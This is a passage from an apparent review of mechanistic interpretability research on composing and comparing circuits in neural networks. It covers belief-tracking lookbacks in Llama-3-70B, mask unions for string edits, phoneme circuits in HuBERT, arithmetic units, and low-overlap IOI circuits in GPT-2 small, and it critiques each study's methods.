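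The architecture does not rule out deeper chains either. Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths problems did use more layers for later steps. The effect was stronger in models that reuse the same layers, which is consistent with the success of Zhang's looped model.

### A chain that works

The two-hop questions above mostly require a model to recall facts from its weights. Combining facts given in the prompt can be just as hard. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them. The model must combine two of these facts to answer a question. Even at eight billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, no model reliably did better than a one-in-three guess.

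*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain that does work in a larger model, the 80-layer Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The paper used short stories about two characters. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee".

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model first marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second. At the word "coffee", the model stores copies of the marks for Carla and the cup, which together form an address. Next to the address it stores a payload, the information for a later token to retrieve. Here the payload is the mark for "second drink".

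The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their marks also reach the last token, where they form a pointer. The pointer enters an attention head's query and the address enters its key. Because they match, the head attends to "coffee" and retrieves the payload, "second drink". This payload is the first circuit's output and the second circuit's input. It acts as the pointer for another lookback, which matches it to the same mark at "coffee" and retrieves the word itself.

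The researchers tested this account with interchange interventions, which are activation patches between two stories for which the proposed algorithm predicts a specific answer. For the second lookback, they used a story in which Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are different, so the correct answer is "tea". They copied the activation at the last token from this story into the original. If the activation contains the retrieved word, the answer should change to "tea". If it contains only the pointer to the first drink, the answer should change to "beer", the first drink in the original story, which is not the correct answer in either story.

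Both predictions were right, at different layers. Prakash and colleagues located the earlier signals in a similar way, using 80 cases for each experiment.

| Signal | Location | Layers | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks for character and object | Words for the character and object | 20–34 | Beer |
| Address and payload of the first lookback | Words for the drinks | 33–38 | Beer |
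| Pointer to the correct drink | Last token | 34–52 | Beer |
| Retrieved word | Last token | After 56 | Tea |

The first experiment worked only when the researchers kept the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the address changed along with the pointer, and the two still matched. In the second experiment, they swapped activations between identical words in stories that had the two sentences in opposite orders, so the word "beer" stayed the same but was now marked as the second drink.

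This is strong evidence for composability, because knowing the interface let the researchers predict an answer that copying from either story wouldn't produce. The evidence comes from simple stories that the model already answered correctly, though Prakash and colleagues report similar results in two other models.

The lookbacks are also consistent with the finding that late layers write little that later tokens use. The pointer is in place by layer 34 and the address by layer 38, both in the first half of the model, so the heads between layers 52 and 56 only have to retrieve information that is already there.

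One circuit's output can reach another only if it is ready before the layer that reads it, at a position that layer reads from, and in a form it can use. An experiment on planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how much position can matter. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and found features for the planned rhyme "rabbit" at the line break, before the second line began. When they suppressed the planned rhymes and activated a feature for "green" at the line break, the model's prediction for the final word changed. The same intervention had no effect at any other token they tried.

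Another lookback in the stories shows what happens when the form doesn't match. If the prompt specifies that Carla can't see what Bob does, the model answers "unknown" when asked what she believes his bottle contains. Prakash and colleagues patched in activations from a version in which she can see him, which should change the answer to "beer". Patching the sentence about who can see whom worked between layers 10 and 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, neither patch worked alone, but patching both places together did. The researchers' explanation is that after a single patch, the pointer comes from one story and the address from the other, so the head finds no match.

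## Joining circuits for string edits and other small tasks

In two-hop questions and stories about beliefs, the model has to pass one circuit's output to the next. Some researchers have instead extracted circuits from a network and joined them. The joined circuits can sometimes do things that none of the originals could, but this doesn't always mean that one circuit receives another's output.

### Circuits for ten string edits

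In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a transformer on PCFG SET, a dataset in which each input names an operation and supplies the string or strings to edit. For example, "swap B1 Z1 V1 I1 W1" should produce "W1 Z1 V1 I1 B1", and "reverse G1 T1 X1 J1" should produce "J1 X1 T1 G1". Six operations take one string and four take two. A probabilistic context-free grammar, which is a set of rewriting rules with a probability for each, generates the inputs.

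| Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| copy | A B C D | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | A B C D | D C B A |
| swap | A B C D | D B C A |
| shift | A B C D | B C D A |
| append | A B, C D | A B C D |
| prepend | A B, C D | C D A B |
| remove_first | A B, C D | C D |
| remove_second | A B, C D | A B |

Inputs can also nest operations, so the model must apply one to the result of another. The model has about 58 million parameters, with six encoder layers that read the input and six decoder layers that write the output. It got at least 94% of examples right on each one-string operation, but only 83% on prepend and 85% on append.

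To find the circuit for an operation, Mondorf and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and trained a mask. The mask has one entry, m, for each number that an attention or MLP module outputs:

activation used = m × natural activation + (1 − m) × average activation

An entry of 1 keeps the natural activation, and an entry of 0 replaces it with its average over examples of that operation. During training, the entries start as fractions and gradually move to 0 or 1. The training minimises

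mismatch with the full model's output + λ × number of activations kept

A higher setting of λ produces a smaller circuit. For copy, a high λ produced a circuit that kept 2.2% of activations and had a faithfulness of 0.23, where 1 means the same output probabilities as the full model. A low λ produced one that kept 29.8% and had a faithfulness of 0.999. The circuits used in the main experiments all had a faithfulness of at least 0.90. The researchers also tested the method on small transformers compiled from programs, where the correct circuit is known, and it recovered every neuron in that circuit.

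### What the circuits share

Some circuits can perform operations other than their own. The repeat circuit copies a string correctly in 90% of cases and the echo circuit does so in 83%, but the copy circuit can't repeat or echo. The copy circuit scores 0.64 for faithfulness on swap because it still copies the string, which gives the right symbols in the middle. At the positions where copying and swapping give different symbols, it scores 0.01.

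Most pairs of circuits have an intersection over union between 0.20 and 0.30. Two random circuits that each kept 20% of the activations would score about 0.04/0.36 = 0.11, so the overlap is above chance. But circuits can also overlap because they use the same modules. In the decoder, for instance, the copy circuit consists mostly of cross-attention, which brings in information from the encoder. Other circuits for one-string operations also keep more of the cross-attention than of other decoder modules.

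The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlap more, at 0.36 to 0.42, but they do worse on one another's tasks than several pairs that overlap less. As with the heads that GPT-2 shares between tasks, overlap is weak evidence of reuse because it doesn't show what the shared parts do.

Poor performance on another task is also ambiguous. When Mondorf and colleagues test the repeat circuit on echo, they keep the excluded activations at their averages for repeat. Those averages may include information about the instruction and push the output towards repeating the string, even if the circuit contains parts that could help with echo. The researchers acknowledge that a circuit's behaviour depends on what they exclude as well as what they include. They found noticeably different circuits when they replaced excluded activations with zero instead of an average.

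### What two masks can do together

Mondorf and colleagues then joined pairs of circuits, without further training, by taking the union of their masks. The combined circuit keeps every activation that either circuit keeps and replaces the others with their averages on the first circuit's task.

| Union | Tested on | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat and reverse | echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
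| swap and repeat | reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| swap and reverse | shift | 7% | 0% | 33% |
| repeat and reverse | copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| swap and reverse | reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |
| reverse and echo | echo | 0% | 93% | 6% |
| swap and repeat | repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |

In the first three rows, the union does much better than either of its parts. The last two rows are clear failures because the union loses most or all of an old function, which doesn't usually happen when someone adds a new function to a program. Adding the reverse circuit to the echo circuit nearly destroys its ability to echo, and the union of swap and repeat can't repeat a string at all.

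The 78% on echo is surprising because echo turns A B C into A B C C, while applying repeat and reverse in either order gives C B A C B A. The union therefore can't be producing echo by applying one operation after the other.

A more likely explanation is that the full model already performs echo almost perfectly, and the union restores more of the full model. If the reverse circuit contains activations that echo needs but the repeat circuit lacks, keeping both sets will restore echo. Mondorf and colleagues similarly suggest that the union may move the repeat circuit's activations towards those of the reverse circuit and end up close to a task that the model can do. A useful control would add the same number of randomly chosen activations to the repeat circuit. If accuracy on echo rose just as much, the reverse circuit would have contributed nothing specific.

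Some of the other scores may also be partly due to short strings. Swap and reverse give the same output when a string has two or three symbols, and shift gives that output too when it has two. The swap circuit's 27% on reverse could come partly from such strings, even if the circuit can't reverse longer ones.

### Why a union is not a connection

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of methods for constructing transformers by hand, distinguishes two ways to combine networks. In serial composition, one network processes the output of another. In parallel composition, two networks run side by side in a wider network, each with its own dimensions. The union of two masks is closer to parallel composition, except that both circuits write to the same dimensions and can interfere with each other.

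Suppose a small network receives a positive number x. Its single hidden layer has two neurons, which both read x and add their results to the same output. Circuit D consists of the first neuron and doubles the number. Circuit P consists of the second neuron and adds one. If x is 5, the possible combinations give:

| What runs | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| D alone | 2 × 5 | 10 |
| P alone | 5 + 1 | 6 |
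| Union of D and P | 10 + 6 | 16 |
| D's output as P's input | 10 + 1 | 11 |
| P's output as D's input | 2 × 6 | 12 |

The union computes 3x + 1, which neither circuit can compute alone. If the experimenters had tested the union on a task whose answer was 3x + 1, they would have reported a new capability. But D's output never reaches P, because both neurons read the original input at the same time.

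The union also can't perform either of the original tasks, although both circuits work perfectly when they run separately. The failure of a union is therefore weak evidence about whether two circuits can be connected, as is its success.

To test a connection, the experimenters would have to replace P's input with D's output and check that P gives 11. For the string circuits, they would nest one operation inside a different one, such as repeating the result of a swap. They would have to find an activation that holds the swapped string, insert it where the repeat circuit reads its string, and check the output. Mondorf and colleagues tested their unions only on inputs with one kind of operation, sometimes nested inside itself. Their circuits also run from the input to the output, so the masks don't specify where to make such a connection.

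A union is a more natural choice when two circuits produce separate results and neither needs the other's output. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found circuits in a vision transformer that recognise particular classes of image, then used the union of two of them to tell the two classes apart, again without further training. This works as long as the union preserves each circuit's evidence for its own class.

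### Thirty-nine phoneme circuits and a syllable

Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *CircuitTree*, joined many more circuits in HuBERT, a 12-layer transformer that processes speech. Their recordings from 20 speakers contain 10,329 English syllables, each with one consonant and one vowel in either order. They extracted 15 vowel circuits and 24 consonant circuits, each of which detects whether a syllable contains a particular phoneme.

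They found these circuits with DiscoGP, a method that Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) developed for language models in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. DiscoGP trains masks over the model's weights and the connections between its components. It sets weights and connections outside the circuit to zero instead of an average value, which makes it harder for information from the rest of the model to reach the circuit. The training also favours circuits whose removal leaves the rest of the model performing at chance on the task.

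Wei and colleagues first tried simple unions of two phoneme circuits, which did much worse than running the two circuits separately. They give two reasons. Some circuits keep 2–3% of the weights and others keep 15–20%, so the larger circuit dominates the union. A weight that one circuit needs can also harm another.

To deal with the difference in size, they rescale each circuit's part of the union. If two circuits keep 2% and 18% of a weight matrix, the geometric mean is

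√(0.02 × 0.18) = 0.06

The algorithm multiplies the smaller circuit by 0.06/0.02 = 3 and the larger by 0.06/0.18 = 1/3. To limit interference, it then goes through the masks one matrix at a time and merges the two circuits' masks only if neither circuit's F1 score falls more than 0.02 below its score when run alone. Otherwise each circuit keeps its own mask for that matrix.

CircuitTree extends this to many circuits by merging them in pairs, then merging the pairs into groups of four, and so on. It records which matrices each group shares, so if a group of four can't share a matrix, two circuits in it that already share that matrix can continue to do so. On the task of choosing among all 15 vowels, merging in this order gave 81.8% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for separate circuits and 77.9% for adding one vowel at a time.

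The merged circuits do slightly better than the unmodified HuBERT with an ordinary classifier, which has 79.8% accuracy on test data. The paper also lists 86.4% for the unmodified HuBERT, but that is its accuracy on training data. Both figures come from *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026).

### What joins the phonemes

To transcribe a syllable, Wei and colleagues use another circuit as a gate that determines whether the consonant or the vowel comes first. The vowel circuits then select a vowel, the consonant circuits select a consonant, and the system puts the two phonemes into a template in the order set by the gate.

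| System | Syllables transcribed correctly |
|---|---|
| 39 separate phoneme circuits | 66.0% |
| The same circuits merged with CircuitTree | 64.8% |

Merging the circuits lowers performance by only 1.2 percentage points, which is good evidence that many phoneme detectors can share most of their masks. The paper reports 99.5% sharing, which is the proportion of mask matrices shared by at least some of the phonemes. Only 30.3% are shared by all of them.

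The separate circuits can already transcribe syllables when they use the same gate and template, so the new capability doesn't come from the merger. The system joins the circuits outside HuBERT. The gate is a circuit in the model, but its output only determines how the system uses the other circuits' outputs. Vowel and consonant circuits don't receive each other's activations. Most of the matrices differ between at least some phonemes, so CircuitTree doesn't produce one circuit that can detect every phoneme in a single pass.

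The final accuracy is about what we would expect from two independent classifiers. If the gate were always right and vowel and consonant errors were unrelated, a vowel accuracy of 82.3% and a consonant accuracy of about 80% would give 66%. In the earlier paper, simple classifiers on the unmodified HuBERT got 79.8% of vowels and 78.2% of consonants right on test data. If their errors were also unrelated, they would get both right about 62% of the time, without any circuits.

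It is also unclear how much of each phoneme circuit HuBERT had learned before the search for circuits began. Wei and colleagues trained masks over a HuBERT with random weights and a random classifier, and the masked models still classified 77.3% of vowels and 57.4% of consonants correctly. With the pretrained model and a trained classifier, they classified 89.2% and 79.4% correctly. Wei and colleagues reasonably take the gaps as evidence that pretraining contributes something. But a search that can build a fairly good vowel classifier from random weights may also build part of one in a trained model, so we can't assume that HuBERT uses these circuits when it runs normally.

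### Arithmetic units connected through their outputs

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, connected one extracted unit's output to another's input. They did this in a plain multilayer perceptron with three hidden layers of 300 neurons, which, unlike a transformer, has no attention heads or residual stream. They also found task-specific sets of weights in a tiny transformer but didn't try to connect them.

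The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 127 and written as seven binary digits (bits). It learns five calculations at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each calculation has its own group of seven outputs. When a result needs more than seven bits, the network must give only the last seven, which give the remainder after division by 128.

To extract the unit for one calculation, Shi and colleagues set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much the outputs for that calculation changed. In each weight matrix, they kept the quarter of the weights with the largest effects, except any that had almost no effect, and set the rest to zero.

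They then used the units to compute a(a + b) in two ways:

- The addition unit computes a + b. Its output and the original a become the inputs of the multiplication unit.
- The squaring unit computes a² while the multiplication unit computes ab. Their outputs become the inputs of the addition unit.

Each unit's output was rounded to 0 or 1 before it passed to the next unit. With a = 20 and b = 10, the first route computes a + b = 30 and then 30 × 20 = 600, which leaves a remainder of 88 when divided by 128. In the second route, a² = 400 leaves 16 and ab = 200 leaves 72, which also add up to 88. Dropping the higher bits at the intermediate step therefore doesn't change the result.

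Each unit ran as a separate copy of the network with its own mask. The researchers didn't merge masks or change any weights after extraction. Both routes worked, and the first was slightly more accurate on average. In networks trained with the two strongest sparsity settings, both routes were at least as accurate as the full network's outputs for a(a + b).

Accuracy here is the share of individual bits that are correct, which makes this result less impressive. A connected pair of units can match the full network's accuracy and still get many answers wrong. The weakest full network got 78.2% of the bits right. If errors were independent, it would get all seven bits of an answer right only about 18% of the time (0.782⁷). Guessing each bit at random would score 50%, which is 64% of that network's accuracy.

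Shi and colleagues encouraged sparsity by penalising the absolute size of the weights, which made the units smaller and more specialised. Without the penalty, the units kept nearly a quarter of the weights and didn't fully preserve their own calculations. A mild penalty improved their accuracy without making them much smaller. A stronger one also made them much smaller, and the smallest unit for a(a + b) in the connection experiment kept about 1.1% of the weights.

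The researchers also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how concentrated each weight's importance was on one calculation. In the deepest hidden layer, the median rose from 0.28 without the penalty to 0.88 with a strong one, while the first layer remained more general. A penalty on the squares of the weights, which shrinks them but seldom makes them zero, produced larger and less accurate units.

Both routes also worked without the penalty, though with much larger units, so units don't have to be sparse to be connected. The paper reports a score that rises steadily with sparsity, but this score divides accuracy by the size of the unit extracted directly for a(a + b), which neither route uses. As the paper acknowledges, the score doesn't measure how efficiently the connected units use their weights.

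This is serial composition, because the second unit has to operate on the first unit's output. The connection was easy to specify, though, because each unit runs from the network's input to its output and uses the same seven-bit format at both ends. Two networks trained separately on addition and multiplication could be connected in the same way. A stronger test of modular circuits would be to look for a + b in a hidden layer while the network computes a(a + b), replace it with the sum of another pair of numbers, and check whether the answer becomes a times the new sum.

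## Low-overlap circuits that perform one task

Most of the circuits described so far came from a single search. If a second search for the same task returns different connections, the model may have two mechanisms, or the two circuits may describe the same mechanism in different ways. Two mechanisms would be good candidates for equivalent supply, because they would perform the same task on the same inputs.

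Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this ambiguity in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, one network could contain several circuits that made no errors, and one circuit could fit several interpretations. The number of valid explanations grew steeply with network size. Language models have too many circuits to check them all, but researchers can repeat a search, favoring circuits that differ from those already found.

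### A search that avoids earlier circuits

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this mainly in GPT-2 small. They started from DiscoGP, the mask-training method behind the phoneme circuits in HuBERT, but masked only the connections between components (edges) and left the weights alone. For each edge e, training adjusts the probability pₑ of keeping it. The search minimises

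task error + λ₁ × (average of pₑ over all edges) + λ₂ × (success of the model without the subgraph) + λ₃ × (sum of pₑ over edges in earlier subgraphs) / (number of edges)

The first three terms favour a subgraph that is accurate, small and necessary. The last term, which is new, penalises reusing an edge but does not forbid it.

On indirect object identification (IOI), this produced two subgraphs, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289, out of about 32,500. With all other edges set to zero, each subgraph ranks the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. A and B share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them, an intersection over union (IoU) of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, roughly half as many.

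| Task | Accuracy of the two subgraphs | IoU with the penalty | IoU without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% |
| "Margaret is describing" → "herself" | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% |
| "This woman sees these" → "eyes" | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% |
| Next parameter name in Python documentation | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% |

(The accuracies are for the subgraphs found with the penalty.)

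Without the penalty, the circuits found by two searches for IOI overlap more than ten times as much as random sets of edges would. Some edges are evidently much easier for the search to use than others, and it finds the more unusual subgraphs only when the penalty is applied.

A and B overlap by 64.2% when counted by components instead of edges. Most of this overlap would be expected by chance, because each subgraph contains about 70% of the components and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 54%. The two subgraphs therefore differ mainly in how they connect their components.

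### Twenty searches and a shared core

Chen and colleagues then repeated the IOI search 20 times with the penalty. The subgraphs averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one subgraph appeared in all 20. In another model, Pythia-160M, 39 of 11,470 edges appeared in all 20 subgraphs, although these subgraphs were larger and averaged only 79.6% accuracy. The researchers take the shrinking set of shared edges as evidence that the searches aren't converging on a common mechanism.

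An overlap of only 11 edges is weaker evidence against a common mechanism than it may seem. As sets are added, their intersection can only shrink and their union can only grow, so the ratio becomes small after 20 searches even if every subgraph has the same core. The first three subgraphs in the series share 105 edges, whereas three random sets of this size would share less than one on average. It is practically impossible that 11 edges would appear in all 20 subgraphs by chance, especially since the penalty discouraged the search from reusing them.

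These 11 edges also do most of the work. On their own, they get more than 90% of IOI sentences right, so the other 900 or so edges in a typical subgraph add less than ten percentage points. Chen and colleagues searched every combination of the 11 and found that three are enough for 86.7%:

input → first MLP → value input of head 10.7 → output

When they removed these three edges from the 20 subgraphs, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, about chance for a choice between two names. When they excluded the three edges before searching, no search produced a subgraph with more than 80% accuracy. IoU weights every edge equally, so it can be close to zero for two circuits that depend on the same few edges.

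Punzo and colleagues removed an animacy circuit and found almost no backup for it. Chen and colleagues' penalty helps to reconcile the two results, because it let later searches keep the few edges they needed most, while removing the circuit did not. The connection from the input to the first MLP was among the most important in both studies.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that the three edges aren't necessary. They split IOI into sentences where the repeated name comes first, such as "Brian and Justin … Brian said to", and sentences where it comes second. For each half, the search found sparse subgraphs that do the task well without any of the three edges. But the split makes the task easier. If the repeated name always comes first, the answer is always the second name, and a circuit can copy that name without detecting repetition. The new subgraphs may be solving a different problem.

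### How three edges can pick the right name

The three-edge subgraph works alone but doesn't do what the full model does. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover. In the full model it attends mostly to "Mary", the right answer, and lowers that name's logit.

In the subgraph, the same head seems to produce the right answer. Its queries and keys receive only zeros, so it attends to all positions equally. It then lowers each name's logit once for every time the name appears. If each appearance lowers the logit by 2, the logit for "John" falls by 4 and the logit for "Mary" by only 2. "Mary" therefore ends up with the higher logit.

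If this is right, the subgraph counts how often each name appears and doesn't need the duplicate-token heads, the S-inhibition heads or the name movers. It should also do badly when both names appear twice, because the counts are then equal. Wang and colleagues found that the full model still usually ranked the right name higher on such sentences.

Removing any one of the three edges from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or above, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. This is surprising because the edges form a single chain, so removing one already stops whatever passes along it. The second removal must lower accuracy in some other way, perhaps by changing what these edges contribute to other routes. Accuracy of 31% is also well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model picks the wrong name more often than the right one.

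### Are the alternatives active in the full model?

Chen and colleagues distinguish their result from backup heads and the Hydra effect, which appear after researchers damage a model. Their search for subgraphs changes no weights, and every edge it keeps already carries a signal in the intact model. They conclude that several mechanisms for IOI are present and active whenever GPT-2 small does the task.

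They are right that nothing has to take over for a missing part in this experiment. But an edge can carry a signal that doesn't help with the task, as head 10.7 shows. To establish that a subgraph suffices, they also set about 96% of the edges to zero, which is a much larger intervention than knocking out three name movers. A component's behavior under those conditions is weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

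Removing one subgraph at a time is a better test. A and B share only 96 edges, so removing A from the model leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place. If B were a second working mechanism, the model should still do fairly well, but its accuracy is 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing. Removing B leaves most of A in place, and accuracy is 45.8%.

Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both subgraphs, which would make A and B two versions of one mechanism, or the remaining edges interfere with whichever subgraph is left, so that each works only after the experimenters have ablated most of the model. In neither case are A and B independent mechanisms operating side by side. Part of the drop comes from the method, because the search favours subgraphs whose removal breaks the task, but the drop still shows that the model can't use the other subgraph as a backup.

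### What setting activations to zero can do

Chen and colleagues replaced signals from the rest of the model with zeros, as DiscoGP does, to keep that information out of the circuit. But a component may never normally receive a zero, and zeroing may also remove a nearly constant signal that the rest of the model depends on.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) had Qwen3-0.6B choose between two capitals, such as Paris and Stockholm, in ten questions. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their values barely changed from one question to the next, so setting them to zero removed something close to a constant. The 27% drop therefore doesn't show that these neurons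 help the model recall capitals, though such a result would usually be read that way.

The choice of replacement values can also determine whether a circuit works at all. Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits for copying sequences by replacing removed signals with activations from corrupted prompts. When they set the same signals to zero instead, accuracy fell to near chance in models with 410 million or more parameters. A claim that a subgraph can perform a task is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the values given to everything outside the subgraph.

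### A theorem that starts from redundancy

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for low-overlap circuits. They assume that each edge's effect on the logits is approximately linear, so that a circuit C gives

logits(C) ≈ reference + sum of Jₑ over the edges in C

where Jₑ is the contribution of edge e. Different sets can then have the same total. If one edge adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" and two others add 1 each, a circuit with the first edge and a circuit with the other two score "Mary" equally.

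The theorem concerns two edge sets with little overlap whose totals differ by at most δ on every prompt. If δ is less than half of the smallest lead that the model's top answer has over its rivals, both circuits give the same answers as the full model. This condition is sensible because a small change in the logits can't reverse a large lead. But the theorem assumes that two such sets exist, so it derives alternative circuits from redundancy that it doesn't prove. It also assumes that each pruned circuit's logits stay within δ of the full model's, which is most of what "faithful" means.

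The proof includes a counting argument for why matching sets should exist. The range of each logit is divided into small intervals, and each combination of intervals, one per logit, forms a box. Every edge set has totals that fall into one of these boxes. If there are more edge sets than boxes, at least two sets must share a box, so their totals nearly match. A further count shows when two sets in the same box must also have little overlap.

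This argument needs many more edge sets than boxes, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of logits being matched. The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge for each head and each MLP, which gives GPT-2 small 12 × 13 = 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶ edge sets. A test with 100 prompts and two names per prompt has 200 logits. Even with only two intervals per logit, there would be 2²⁰⁰ boxes, far more than the number of edge sets. Matching sets may still exist, but the argument doesn't guarantee them for a test this size.

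Two sets in the same box also agree only with each other, and both could favour "John". To establish agreement with the full model, the argument needs the separate premise about the logits of pruned circuits, and the linear approximation is hard to defend when a circuit omits 96% of the edges. The argument is a plausible sketch of how a model could have many circuits that reach the same output, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 small contains several mechanisms for IOI. Because it compares only logits, it also doesn't show whether any two circuits supply the same signal before the logits.

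### Different edges without different mechanisms

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found circuits with limited overlap, but they concluded that the circuits implement a single mechanism. They kept the task the same and varied how common the prompt's words are in the training data. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. The words come from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of the bands, which makes five conditions. The researchers ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models and obtained 75 circuits.

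They used ACDC, which goes through the edges one by one and removes those whose replacement hardly changes the output. Chen and colleagues had shown that ACDC returned different IOI circuits when they changed only the arbitrary order in which it examined the heads within a layer. About half of an average circuit's edges still appeared every time.

Circuits from the same band were only slightly more alike than circuits from different bands. The difference should have been much larger if rare and common words used different mechanisms. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of a band's edges recurred in all three searches for that band, yet each circuit worked about as well on the words from another search as on those from its own search. Most of the variation between circuits therefore arises even within a single band.

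The next test started from the edges common to all five conditions and added edges that appeared in only one condition. If these extra edges were specialised, they should mainly help with words from their own band.

| Model | IoU within a band | IoU between bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
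| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

(Gains are in percentage points of accuracy.)

The extra edges helped with every band almost equally. They helped more than the same number of random edges, which added at most about three points, but their accuracy alone was zero. The core edges, which appear in at least three of the five conditions, match the full circuits almost exactly on their own in all but the smallest model. The core contains most of the previous-token and induction heads that form the standard copying circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, it includes all 25 heads with the typical induction attention pattern.

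The results also depend on whether researchers define a circuit by its edges or its components. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy in Pythia-1.4B was about 12%. It rose to about 97% when they kept every outgoing connection of the components those edges belong to. Many studies evaluate circuits in this second way, which lets signals travel along edges that the search rejected. A circuit can therefore look complete and stable when listed as components, even if its list of edges looks incomplete and changes from search to search. Similarly, A and B in GPT-2 small overlap far more in their components than in their edges.

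Equal accuracy alone does not show that two circuits share a mechanism, since two different algorithms can both copy words. A and B are also equally accurate on IOI, and Chen and colleagues conclude from this that they do not share a mechanism. In the copying circuits, the shared core makes a single mechanism more likely. By the same standard, the 20 IOI subgraphs look more like variants of one mechanism than like 20 mechanisms, because they share a core that gets most sentences right and they fail without part of it.

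Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests can detect a real difference between circuits. They trained small transformers in which one cue means "copy from the prompt" and another means "answer from memory". Six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the tests showed that the circuits differed in function as well as structure.

The evidence for a single copying mechanism is incomplete. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the other circuits' edges. Edges between whole components also can't show whether a head carries different signals on different prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study by Franco and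 colleagues (2026) in which a name-mover head carried different signals on different IOI templates.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz's second study measured redundancy within a group of neurons small enough to test every combination. It used two-hop questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar and the bridge entity is Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations at the last token with those from the first-hop question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

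Across three models with one to two billion parameters, patching the 12 selected neurons made the bridge entity more likely than the right answer in 28 of 32 cases. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each selected group. The smallest subset that reversed the preference contained one to eight neurons, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each reversed the preference.

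These disjoint subsets needn't carry the same signal. The neurons' effects were nearly additive, so a subset reverses the answer when its total effect exceeds the answer's lead. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 1. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons are enough, and the 12 divide into three disjoint subsets that each reverse the answer. If the lead is 7.5, it takes eight of the same neurons, and any two sets of eight share at least four.

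The results fit this pattern. Disjoint subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer's logit led by less than 4, but in only 4 of 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the exact numbers should be read with caution. The disjoint subsets also passed only one test, a comparison of two logits. For The Lion King in Qwen3-1.7B, Yavuz checked four subsets by letting the model write its answer, and all four contained the same two neurons.

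Part of the effect is disruption, because patching the 12 neurons with activations from an unrelated two-hop question, which contain nothing about Simba, also removed most of the right answer's lead in a typical case. The neurons can change an answer, but they aren't a circuit that can produce one by themselves. The rest of the model was still running, and it did most of the computation that turned the patched activations into "Simba".

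The groups weren't general parts for answering two-hop questions either. Each group reduced the lead by more than 150% on its own question, enough to reverse the answer, and it also worked on rephrasings of that question. On other questions, the same neurons typically reduced the lead by only 9–18%.

### Features, connections and circuits

"Redundancy" can refer to different things in these studies. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, a philosophical paper, distinguish three levels at which a model can have several of something:

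- **Features:** several features represent one concept, like the group of features for Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku.
- **Connections:** several paths within a circuit contribute to the same result, like Haiku's direct path from Dallas to Austin and its path through Texas.
- **Circuits:** several circuits can each perform the whole task.

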